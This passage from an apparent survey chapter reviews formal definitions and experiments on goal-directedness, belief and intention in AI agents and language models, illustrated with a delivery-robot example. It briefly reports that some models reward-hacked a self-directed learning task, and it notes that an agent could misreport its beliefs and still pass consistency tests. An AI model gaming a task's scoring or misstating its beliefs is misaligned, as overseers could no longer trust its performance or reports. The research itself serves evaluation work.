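The causal definition sorts systems into agents and non-agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how goal-directed a system is, based on Dennett's idea that attributing goals is justified when it helps to predict behaviour. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a candidate utility function predicts the system's actions than chance does.

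A system can pursue a goal without pursuing it well, so MacDermott and colleagues allow for every level of success. For each average utility that the system could reach, they take the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in every other respect. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) For a single decision, these policies have the form

π(a | s) = exp(β × EU(a, s)) / Σ exp(β × EU(a′, s))

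Here s is what the system observes, a is an action, EU is the expected utility of that action, and the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number β expresses how reliably the system picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes ever closer to always choosing the best. The measure is then

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of ln π(a | s) − ln(1/n)

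where n is the number of available actions and the average is over what the system actually does. With several decisions, one adds up the terms for each.

A clumsy robot goes against the signal on one trip in five, whatever the signal shows. Its average payoff is 6.7 a trip, compared with 7.5 for a robot that always follows the signal and 5.5 for one that tosses a coin. The goal of a high payoff predicts the clumsy robot's choices best when β is about one third. The predicted probability that it follows the signal is then 0.73 for "open" and 0.84 for "closed", because going against "open" lowers the average payoff by only 3 and going against "closed" lowers it by 5. After an "open" signal, the average log probability of the robot's actual choices is 0.8 × ln 0.73 + 0.2 × ln 0.27, or −0.51. The same calculation for "closed", with 0.84 and 0.16, also gives −0.51. Chance gives ln 0.5, or −0.69,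 so the robot's MEG is the difference, 0.18.

A robot that always follows the signal scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. MacDermott and colleagues calculate a score of 0.19 for a mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese four times out of five. The clumsy robot scores slightly less because it makes serious mistakes as often as minor ones, and one would expect something that wants a high payoff to make serious mistakes less often.

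MEG is zero for a system that acts at random or cannot affect the utility, and doubling all the payoffs does not change it. A robot that always goes against the signal also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the payoffs. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such systems a negative score. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, so a higher score on a longer task needn't mean a stronger goal.

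### Where the candidate goal comes from

Someone has to propose a goal before MEG can be calculated, and with a real agent we may have no idea what to propose. MacDermott and colleagues therefore search through a whole class of utility functions and report the highest score. They tried this on a small grid with a cliff along one edge, using policies that were optimal for reaching a goal area. As they enlarged the area from one square to four along each of two edges, the score for the intended goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at it. The score from the search stayed between about 32 and 35. The policies always headed for the nearest squares of the area, so the search found that a narrower goal consisting of those squares alone predicted the policies better than the goal the researchers had used to compute them.

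A wide enough search for a system's goals will always find one, since any fixed rule is optimal for the goal of following that rule. MacDermott and colleagues accept that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for goal-directedness if the utility can depend on the system's own actions. They say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would therefore not be very insightful. Instead, they consider only goals about other things, such as which square the agent reaches. But then a low score may just mean that the researchers left out the variable the system's goal is about.

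The remedy also doesn't deal with the wired robot, which follows the signal perfectly and so scores 0.69 for wanting a high payoff. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that calculating MEG under interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones. For example, if we change the road's payoff to 9.5, the calculating robot switches to the road and still scores 0.69. The wired robot keeps taking the bridge after every "open" signal, and its score falls to 0.28. We could restore its score by saying that it wants to follow the signal, but this only restates its wiring as a desire.

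*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent, and doubts that agents can be distinguished from non-agents in principle. Every score does depend on a choice of model. But if the investigator names the candidate goal and the intervention in advance, the fall in the wired robot's score from 0.69 to 0.28 doesn't depend on the observer. The fall is evidence against that goal, though it doesn't show which other goals might fit.

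### Agents against devices

MEG compares a goal with chance, which is an easy opponent to beat. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare goals with the hypothesis that the system is a device, which merely responds to its inputs by some rule. If both hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals under consideration, and D is the same average over all the device rules. A hypothesis that could accommodate almost any behaviour gives each one a low probability, so it loses to a hypothesis that predicted what happened.

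They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons and usually took a best step towards it. Under the device hypotheses, it followed a rule that determined each step from the previous step and whatever was directly in front of it. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability of each path, so the hypothesis with the lower number fits better, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7.

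| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle that went straight to a balloon was about 940 times more likely to be an agent than a device. The triangle that took 66 steps to reach its balloon was also classified as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by following any simple rule.

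On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back towards a different one. With a single fixed goal, the agent hypothesis scored 92.1, worse than the device hypothesis at 64.5 (lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change along the way, the agent hypothesis scored 30.3. Adding a hypothesis can therefore reverse the conclusion about a path.

Kenton and colleagues object that the test doesn't work when a system can do only a few things. The delivery robot, for example, has only four possible fixed rules, each about as short as a statement of its goal. Orseau and colleagues similarly consider the thermostat a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. They also discuss the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves, which plays well even without searching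 ahead. Describing its mechanism would take a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short.

### Counting options instead of goals

*Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a neuroscience theory in which an agent has beliefs about the hidden state of the world and preferences about what it will observe. The agent chooses actions it expects to produce preferred observations or reduce its uncertainty. Because the beliefs and preferences are explicit in the model, an observer can trace each action back to them.

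They measure agency by empowerment, the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of action could carry about what it observes next. Empowerment is highest when every action leads to a distinguishable result. In their example, a simulated agent in a maze can go left, go right or visit a cue. Cheese is on one side and an electric shock on the other, and the agent stays on whichever side it enters. Before it sees the cue, left and right offer the same gamble, so it effectively has two options and its empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. After the cue, all three actions have different expected results and empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. If the agent goes left or right first, its later actions make no difference and its empowerment is 0.

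Empowerment measures how much an agent could control, not whether it is trying to achieve anything. At the fork, the road always gives a payoff of 6 and the bridge always gives 10 or 0, so one can tell from the payoff which route a robot took. The calculating robot, the wired robot and a robot that tosses a coin therefore all have an empowerment of 1 bit. Wilson and colleagues recognise a related problem. If one counts only the actions that an agent would choose given its preferences, an agent that loves cheese always has an empowerment of 0, because it always does the same thing. Their maze is a toy model, and they didn't test language models.

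### Inability and lack of effort

A language model that fails at a task may be unable to do it, or may not be using the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two with this formula:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score possible with the system's abilities − random score)

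A result of 1 means the system made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose separate tests show that the clumsy robot's camera misreads one signal in ten. If the robot acted on every reading, it would average 7.1. It actually averages 6.7, and a random robot averages 5.5, so its goal-directedness is (6.7 − 5.5) / (7.1 − 5.5) = 0.75. The camera's errors explain half of the robot's shortfall from 7.5.

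For language models, Everitt and colleagues used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high and four tasks:

- *Information gathering.* Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements with a typical error of 10%. The model can repeat a measurement as often as it likes.
- *Cognitive effort.* Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible.
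- *Plan and execute.* Build those towers too, while one action in five is replaced by a random one and irrelevant text sometimes appears.
- *Combined.* Do all of this without being told the heights.

The researchers measured each ability separately. For the first task, they asked the model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. This agent's score was the best possible with the model's abilities.

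"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models of 2024 and early 2025 from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three to five blocks, with 30 runs for each setting. Most were not fully goal-directed, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured a block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully.

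The measure distinguished effort from performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness there. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were excellent at building towers as instructed but no better than the others at the whole task, so their goal-directedness was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a general property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it didn't come close to using its full abilities.

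Attributing the shortfall to a lack of effort assumes that the model understood how the parts of the task fitted together, an assumption Everitt and colleagues checked by reading the logs. The explanation also assumes that short tasks demand less motivation than long ones. They tested only the goal in the prompt, but developers may have trained these models to keep answers short and finish quickly, so a model that measures each block once might be pursuing brevity very effectively.

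### Newer experiments

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports an experiment in which five models chose their own goals. People doing the same task typically explored widely and learned gradually. Some models instead engaged in reward hacking, scoring well by exploiting how the task is scored, and others did poorly throughout. A model's skill at pursuing an assigned goal is therefore a poor guide to which goals it will choose.

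In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model's behaviour and also examined its internals. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through grids to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to its performance, as one would expect if it was pursuing the goal rather than relying on a quirk of the layout. When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when there was no door to open, it still picked up the useless key on 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the prompt didn't fully override this association.

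They also trained a probe to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, which suggests that the model was often pursuing the goal with a mistaken map. But some of these matches would occur by chance, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the reconstructed map did.

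A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, just as the wired robot displays an estimate that has no effect on its steering. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's activity in a single layer at the places where their probe had read the map, its moves didn't change. Altering all the layers at once had an effect, but only when the change was made at the text describing the grid or just before the model gave its move. They therefore leave open whether the decoded map causes the model's behaviour. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) also combines probing with intervention, but to study sub-goals, and uses another language model to judge whether the text produced after an intervention matches the intended sub-goal.

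## How beliefs are defined and measured from behaviour

A language model that takes a wrong turn on its way to a goal may be working from a mistaken map, as Arghal and colleagues' grid experiment suggested. Calling the mistake a false belief requires a definition of belief. Ward, Everitt and colleagues proposed one in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), as a step towards defining deception. It refers only to what an agent does and would do. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it, an agent believes a statement if:

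1. it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and
2. it would have acted differently had it observed that the statement is false.

The statement an agent believes must be about variables in a causal model, such as "bridge = open". Such statements can be combined using "and", "or" and "not". The belief is true if the statement is true, and false otherwise.

On Tuesday the delivery robot saw an "open" signal and took the bridge, which was closed. It would also have taken the bridge if it had observed that the bridge was open, but it would have taken the road if it had observed that the bridge was closed. So the robot falsely believed that the bridge was open.

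Sahbane and colleagues give the example of a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender is strong nine times out of ten and weak otherwise, and can stand firm or retreat. The attacker cannot see whether the defender is strong, and wants to attack only a weak one. If the defender always stands firm and the attacker attacks only when the defender retreats, neither can do better by changing only its own policy. When a weak defender stands firm, the attacker holds back, as it would if it had seen that the defender was strong. If it had seen that the defender was weak, it would have attacked. The attacker therefore falsely believes that the defender is strong.

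Both conditions concern what the agent would do if it could observe something it cannot observe now. If an engineer gave both robots a clear view of the bridge and time to learn from it, the calculating robot would start to use the view, but the wired robot would keep following the signal. By this definition, the wired robot has no belief about the bridge, because it would act the same way whether it saw the bridge open or closed.

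### What a single choice leaves out

If the reward for taking the road were 12 instead of 6, the calculating robot would take the road whatever it knew about the bridge. Under the definition, it would then have no belief about the bridge either, even though it would still store an estimate of 0.9 after every "open" signal. The definition covers only statements that affect what the agent does, and on any one task most statements don't. For example, we can't tell whether a coding agent believes that Lima is the capital of Peru by watching it delete a folder.

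Under this definition, the belief attributed to the robot also depends on payoffs as well as confidence. When the road's payoff is 9.5, the robot takes the road even after an "open" signal, despite being 90% confident that the bridge is open. It would also take the road if it observed that the bridge was closed, but would take the bridge if it observed that the bridge was open. By the definition, the robot therefore believes that the bridge is closed. A single choice shows only whether the robot's confidence is above or below the level at which it would switch routes.

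We can learn more by varying the road's payoff and seeing when the robot switches routes. After an "open" signal, the robot takes the bridge as long as the road pays less than 9, and the road when it pays more. Since the bridge pays 10 when open and 0 when closed, the robot must assign a probability of 0.9 to its being open. Inferring degrees of belief from choices in this way is part of a tradition in decision theory. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) traces that tradition to Frank Ramsey's work of 1926. The method works only if we know what the robot wants and it makes no mistakes. A language model may answer the same question differently on different runs, and we cannot look up its payoffs.

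### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, adapted the idea to these conditions. They put many questions about one uncertain fact to a language model and tested whether a single hidden number, which they read as the model's degree of belief, could predict all the answers. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- *Kidney disease.* The model reads the profile of a real patient from a US health survey. The uncertain fact is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
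- *Werewolf.* In this game, players with secret roles try to work out which of them is a werewolf. The model reads a transcript as one of the other players would see it. The uncertain fact is whether a particular player is the werewolf.
- *Social science.* The model reads descriptions of two versions of a survey experiment. The uncertain fact is whether the average result was higher in the first version.

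Each case came with sixteen questions. Three asked how likely the fact was, as a number, as one of five ranges and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for a decision under stated conditions, in three framings. For example, the model might have to:

- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%,
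- accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise, or
- decide on screening when missing a case is 4 times as costly as screening a healthy patient.

Someone who simply maximizes expected points or minimizes expected cost would answer all three the same way, because at a probability of 20%, the bet's expected gain (0.2 × 4) equals its expected loss (0.8 × 1). Smolin and Wilder used four such sets, with thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%.

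In their statistical model, each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1. The probabilities that the language model reports scatter around z. For a yes-or-no decision, the probability P that it answers "yes" follows

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × ln(z / (1 − z)), with β greater than 0

α and β differ from question to question but are the same for every case. Together they set a threshold, the value of z at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and β determines how sharply the choice changes around it. For example, a slightly erratic delivery robot with a threshold at a degree of belief of 0.6 and a β of 2 will take the bridge about 97% of the time when its degree of belief is 0.9, and about 0.5% of the time when it is 0.1.

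The test requires P to rise with z. Without some such restriction, any behaviour would pass, because the digits of a single number could list the sixteen answers. The statistical model also treats the answers as independent once z is known, so z must account for everything they have in common.

Smolin and Wilder tested nine language models, from Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They fitted the statistical model on most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they estimated z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

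The predictions were scored by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Predictions for the most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and z accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in those models' answers. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number, or allowing P to follow a more flexible curve, made almost no difference to the predictions for any of the nine models, so one hidden number seems to be enough.

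Asking a capable model directly for its probability also works well. For the best models, that single answer achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of z estimated from all the other answers.

High concordance alone doesn't show that z is a degree of belief in a particular fact. Every question about a patient came with the same profile, so z might reflect how ill the patient looked, which would make screening a more likely choice whatever the terms. A better test is whether z predicts kinds of decisions that weren't used to fit the statistical model.

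### New framings, new domains and different runs

For that test, Smolin and Wilder used the same α and β for all the questions and added the threshold τ stated or implied in the prompt:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × [ln(z / (1 − z)) − ln(τ / (1 − τ))]

They could fit the equation to the threshold and cost questions and predict the bets, fit it to kidney disease and Werewolf and predict decisions about social science, or change both the framing and the domain. For the most capable models, the predictions put nearly all pairs of cases in the right order and accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in decisions. An impression of how ill a patient looks could hardly explain this, because the equation compares z with a stated probability and also predicts decisions in Werewolf, where there are no patients.

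Predictions for weaker models lost much more accuracy, partly because of framing effects. These models often needed to be more confident to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in terms of a threshold or costs. A model might give an event a 60% probability and still refuse a bet that gains 2 points if it happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to applying the stated threshold in every framing. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, since their answers in all three framings rise and fall together, but may not hold them as probabilities. Reluctance to bet could also come from a dislike of risk, which is a preference rather than a belief.

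They also tested how much a model's belief about a case depends on the particular run. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's answers on a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. In a follow-up test, answers given after one piece of reasoning helped predict decisions made after another on the same case, but answers given after the same piece usually predicted them better. Runs of one model therefore share much, but not all, of their belief about a case.

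These results all concern single decisions about yes-or-no facts, with the evidence supplied in the prompt. A language model agent repairing a program has to find its own evidence, act on it and keep track of it over perhaps hundreds of steps. Smolin and Wilder leave such tasks to future work. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) studied models in the middle of a game with hidden information and found that a model's move didn't always match the belief it stated at that moment.

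### When stated beliefs and choices come apart

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether the probabilities that models state could be the beliefs behind their decisions. They derived two conditions that the stated probabilities must meet. First, the stated probability of an event must reflect all the information about that event that the model uses in its decision. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses it in only one group. If the disease turns out to be more common in that group, the model used information that the 30% didn't reflect. Second, as the stated probability of disease rises, the model's choices must shift towards actions that are better if the disease is present.

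Yamin and colleagues prove that behaviour meets both conditions exactly when some nearly rational agent with those beliefs could have produced it. Such an agent tends to choose the better option, but it may choose partly at random or favour a default. The agent may have almost any goal, as long as the value of an action depends only on the action and whether the patient has the disease. Without this restriction, one could always find a goal that fits the behaviour, as with the measures of goal-directedness.

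They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical problems, covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. Each model stated a probability in one conversation and made its decision in another, where it could diagnose the medical condition, rule it out or decline to decide. All sixteen combinations of model and problem failed the condition on information. To see how much this mattered, they predicted whether patients had the medical condition from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the model's decision together. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% or 6% for the others. The condition on shifts in choices was clearly met in nine combinations and clearly violated in only one, Llama on fever.

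So the probabilities that the strongest models state summarise the information behind their decisions fairly well, though incompletely. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar test on z and found only small violations for highly capable models, although they had estimated z partly from the decisions themselves. Passing these tests wouldn't prove that a model holds the belief it states because, as Yamin and colleagues point out, a sufficiently sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

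*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three settings and found larger gaps.

In one test, a model gave its confidence in a forecast, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027, and then bet at market odds. For every model, at most 79% of bets were on the side its confidence favoured at those odds, and the GPT models bet against their confidence more often than not. Most of the models had bet correctly on a fair coin, so Pal and colleagues concluded that they understood the task. But a model may have bet on whichever outcome it thought more likely, regardless of the price. If it thinks an event is 60% likely and the market price implies 70%, it should bet against the event. Neither side of a fair coin is more likely, so the coin test can't rule out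 this mistake.

In another setting, models answered trivia questions and could call a search tool that was guaranteed to be right. They tended to search more when less confident, but the link was only moderate for most models and close to zero for some, and models often failed to search when their confidence was near zero. In the last setting, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the best at defending answers they were confident in and giving up answers they were unsure of. The Gemini models did no better than much smaller open models.

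A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the statements it gives 70% confidence are true. In Pal and colleagues' tests, calibration correlated only weakly with whether a model acted on its confidence (0.17 on average). *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models could often state their uncertainty accurately but acted as though mistakes carried almost no penalty, even when the penalty was severe.

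Smolin and Wilder's results probably differ from these partly because their best models are newer. They also told the models to reason before answering, whereas some of Pal and colleagues' measurements came from one-letter replies. And concordance is a lenient measure, since a model that requires far better odds than it should can still score well by accepting bets on the likelier events and refusing the rest. Checking each bet against the model's stated confidence would reveal many contradictions.

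Stated confidence may also measure something other than belief. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that it reflects a model's readiness to commit to an answer more than the answer's correctness. That readiness would also predict many decisions, but it would not easily explain why a capable model that thinks a disease unlikely accepts a bet on it at 19 to 1 and refuses one at 2 to 1.

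### Changing beliefs in the light of evidence

We also expect a belief to change sensibly when new evidence arrives. Bayes' rule gives the exact change. For example, the delivery robot's belief rises from 0.5 to 0.9 after an "open" signal.

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a language model to take in evidence. Some changed the model's beliefs almost as Bayes' rule would, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb that the model had learned. The rules of thumb often led to better results on the task. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' assumptions about the world are wrong, since exact reasoning from false assumptions can do worse than a rough rule. Suppose the robot assumes that the signal is wrong on one trip in ten when it is really wrong on half of them. Following Bayes' rule, it takes the bridge after every "open"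 signal and averages 5 on those trips. A robot that raised its probability that the bridge is open only from 0.5 to 0.55 would take the road and get 6.

These findings make it harder to say what a model believes at a given moment, because its beliefs may depend on how it received the evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that probabilities collected in separate conversations often break basic rules, such as that the probabilities of all possibilities must add up to 1. Within one conversation, the stronger models were mostly consistent. But when models answered without reasoning, they failed to update their probabilities accurately even in simple problems with an exact answer.

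Whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another is a separate question from whether it acts on them. Yamin and colleagues checked whether a model's overall probability for a disease equalled the average of its probabilities for different groups of patients, weighted by its estimate of how common each group was. The models that acted most consistently on their stated probabilities didn't necessarily do well on this check. A person can be bad at probability and still act on what they believe, so failing this check seems to be weaker evidence against attributing a belief than failing to act on it.

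### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in language models. An experimenter can learn what a person believes by offering money for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't collect the money and may not want it. But researchers can read and alter a model's inner activity far more easily than a person's. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an inner representation by which the model marks a statement as true or false, or as more or less probable. They set four conditions for calling this representation a belief, each of which it can meet to varying degrees.

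The accuracy criterion requires the beliefs that researchers decode from a model to be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. Otherwise, those beliefs couldn't help explain why the model does so well.

The representation must be coherent. A model that strongly believes that Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rewording a statement without changing its meaning shouldn't change the measured belief.

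**Uniformity.** The same decoding method should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein include this condition partly because a representation that changed form with every subject would be of little use to researchers.

**Use.** The model must use the representation, in the way one uses a belief, to work out what to write.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe has found truth, because many other properties correlate with truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann later added sentences containing "not", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had not found truth. A probe might also pick up whether most Westerners accept a statement or whether it is easy to check online,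 and either property could be fairly coherent too. The evidence that models represent truth uniformly is mixed at best. Marks and Tegmark found that models sometimes represent truth differently even in closely related statements, such as positive and negative sentences about cities.

A probe could meet the first three conditions and still find something the model doesn't use, like the estimate on the wired robot's screen. To test for use, researchers have to alter the representation and see what changes. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model advising someone who is going out in the rain with a choice of an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's inner activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", and the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. Experiments that implant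 or suppress beliefs build on the same idea.

The test is hard to apply in general because a belief doesn't determine behaviour by itself. A model trying to inform someone and one trying to deceive them would both do better with more true beliefs, but they would write different things. Researchers therefore need some idea of what the model is trying to do before they can say how its answer should change.

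*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models playing strategic games seemed not to make full use of their own estimates of hidden facts, although a probe could recover those estimates even from the parts of the network where the action takes shape. One objection is that the models may have acted on a wider representation, of which the probe found only a part. The paper replies that the models would still have failed to exploit an accurate estimate that was readily available to them, and that the same gap between estimates and moves appeared when the models put their estimates into words. This supports the claim that the models wasted information. But if they acted on some other representation, anyone who predicted their moves from the probe's reading would have been relying on the wrong belief.

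In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein could describe language models as systems that only produced text and did no long-term planning. Language model agents now give observers far more behaviour to study, and Yamin and colleagues' tests don't require paying a model or knowing what it wants. This weakens the case for relying only on evidence from inside the model. Behaviour can show that a stated probability leaves something out, as it did in all sixteen medical tests, and altering the model's internal activity can help to show which representation its decision depended on.

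## What it is for an agent to intend an outcome

Suppose people live beside the approach to the bridge, and the delivery robot wakes them whenever it takes that route, even if the bridge turns out to be closed. After a correct "open" signal, the robot takes the bridge, delivers its parcel quickly and wakes the residents. It causes both outcomes and may foresee both, but it chose the bridge only to deliver the parcel quickly.

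Philosophers often illustrate this difference with two bombers. In the example as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target, foreseeing that the attack will kill civilians. The two may drop the same bombs and kill the same number of people, but only the terror bomber intends the deaths. According to the doctrine, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. Someone who rejects that moral claim may still need the distinction to explain what each bomber did.

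We can tell the bombers apart by asking what each would do if the civilians were going to die anyway. The terror bomber would have no reason to fly, but the tactical bomber would still fly because the military target would still be standing.

Intending an outcome also differs from wanting it and from causing it. The robot does better when the bridge is open, so in a sense it wants the bridge to be open, but it can't intend this because nothing it does can open the bridge. An agent can also intend something without wanting it, as when people intend to exercise but don't want to (*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). And when a faulty signal sent the robot to a closed bridge on Tuesday, the robot caused a failed delivery that it neither wanted nor intended.

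The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an intention for the future (to finish an article this month), acting intentionally (typing on purpose) and the intention *with which* someone acts (typing in order to write an introduction). The philosopher Michael Bratman starts from intentions for the future. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he argues that people are planning creatures who often settle in advance what they will do, so an intention is more than a combination of desires and beliefs. Someone who has decided to fly to Lima on Friday stops considering whether to go and starts looking for a ticket. Computer scientists took over the idea that an intention is a commitment to a plan and wrote belief-desire-intention software, which stores an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba,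 Judson and colleagues, 2023) points out that one can learn what such a program intends by reading its code. Agents produced by machine learning contain no explicit record of this kind.

### The guaranteed-outcome test

Researchers have tried to define the intention with which these agents act. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) turns the question about the bombers into a definition based on structural causal models. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would have acted differently had the action not affected that outcome. The paper assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, which makes it possible to calculate what the agent would have done.

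Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refined this definition for causal influence models. On their definition, an agent intends an outcome if some alternative policy would be at least as good for it once that outcome was guaranteed. The condition is

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with Y held at Y_π in W)

- EU is expected utility, calculated from the agent's own model of the world.
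- π is the policy that the agent follows.
- π̂ is an alternative, taken from a reference set of policies that the agent could have followed instead.
- Y is a set of variables that includes the outcome in question. It can contain several variables because an agent may act for several reasons.
- Y_π stands for the values those variables would have under π.
- W says where the guarantee applies. It lists settings, each of which is one combination of values for the background variables, such as "the bridge is open and the signal works". Each variable in Y can have its own list.

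Y and W must also be minimal, meaning that removing any variable from Y, or any setting from W, makes the inequality false. Otherwise one could add any side effect to Y and call it intended.

To apply this to the robot, we can split its payoff into steps. Delivery over an open bridge is fast and has a payoff of 10, delivery by road is slow and has a payoff of 6, and delivery fails at a closed bridge, for a payoff of 0. The noise adds nothing to the payoff, whether or not it occurs. The robot's policy is to follow the signal, and the alternative policy is to always take the road.

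| Setting | Share of trips | Follow the signal | Always take the road | Road, with fast delivery guaranteed in the first setting | Road, with the noise guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge open, signal works | 45% | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Bridge open, signal faulty | 5% | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Bridge closed, signal works | 45% | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Bridge closed, signal faulty | 5% | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
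| Average | | 7.5 | 6 | 7.8 | 6 |

With fast delivery guaranteed, the road is worth 7.8, slightly more than the bridge because the robot also avoids trips to a closed bridge. The robot therefore no longer has a reason to use the bridge. Without any guarantee, the road is worth only 6, so we can't make Y or W any smaller. This means the robot intends fast delivery on trips when the bridge is open and the signal works.

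Guaranteeing the noise leaves the road's value at 6, so the robot still prefers to follow the signal. Guaranteeing both the noise and the fast delivery would satisfy the inequality, but guaranteeing the fast delivery alone is enough, so the minimality condition excludes the noise and the robot doesn't intend to wake anyone. This would still be true if the robot lost a point for the noise, because guaranteeing the noise would then make the road less attractive.

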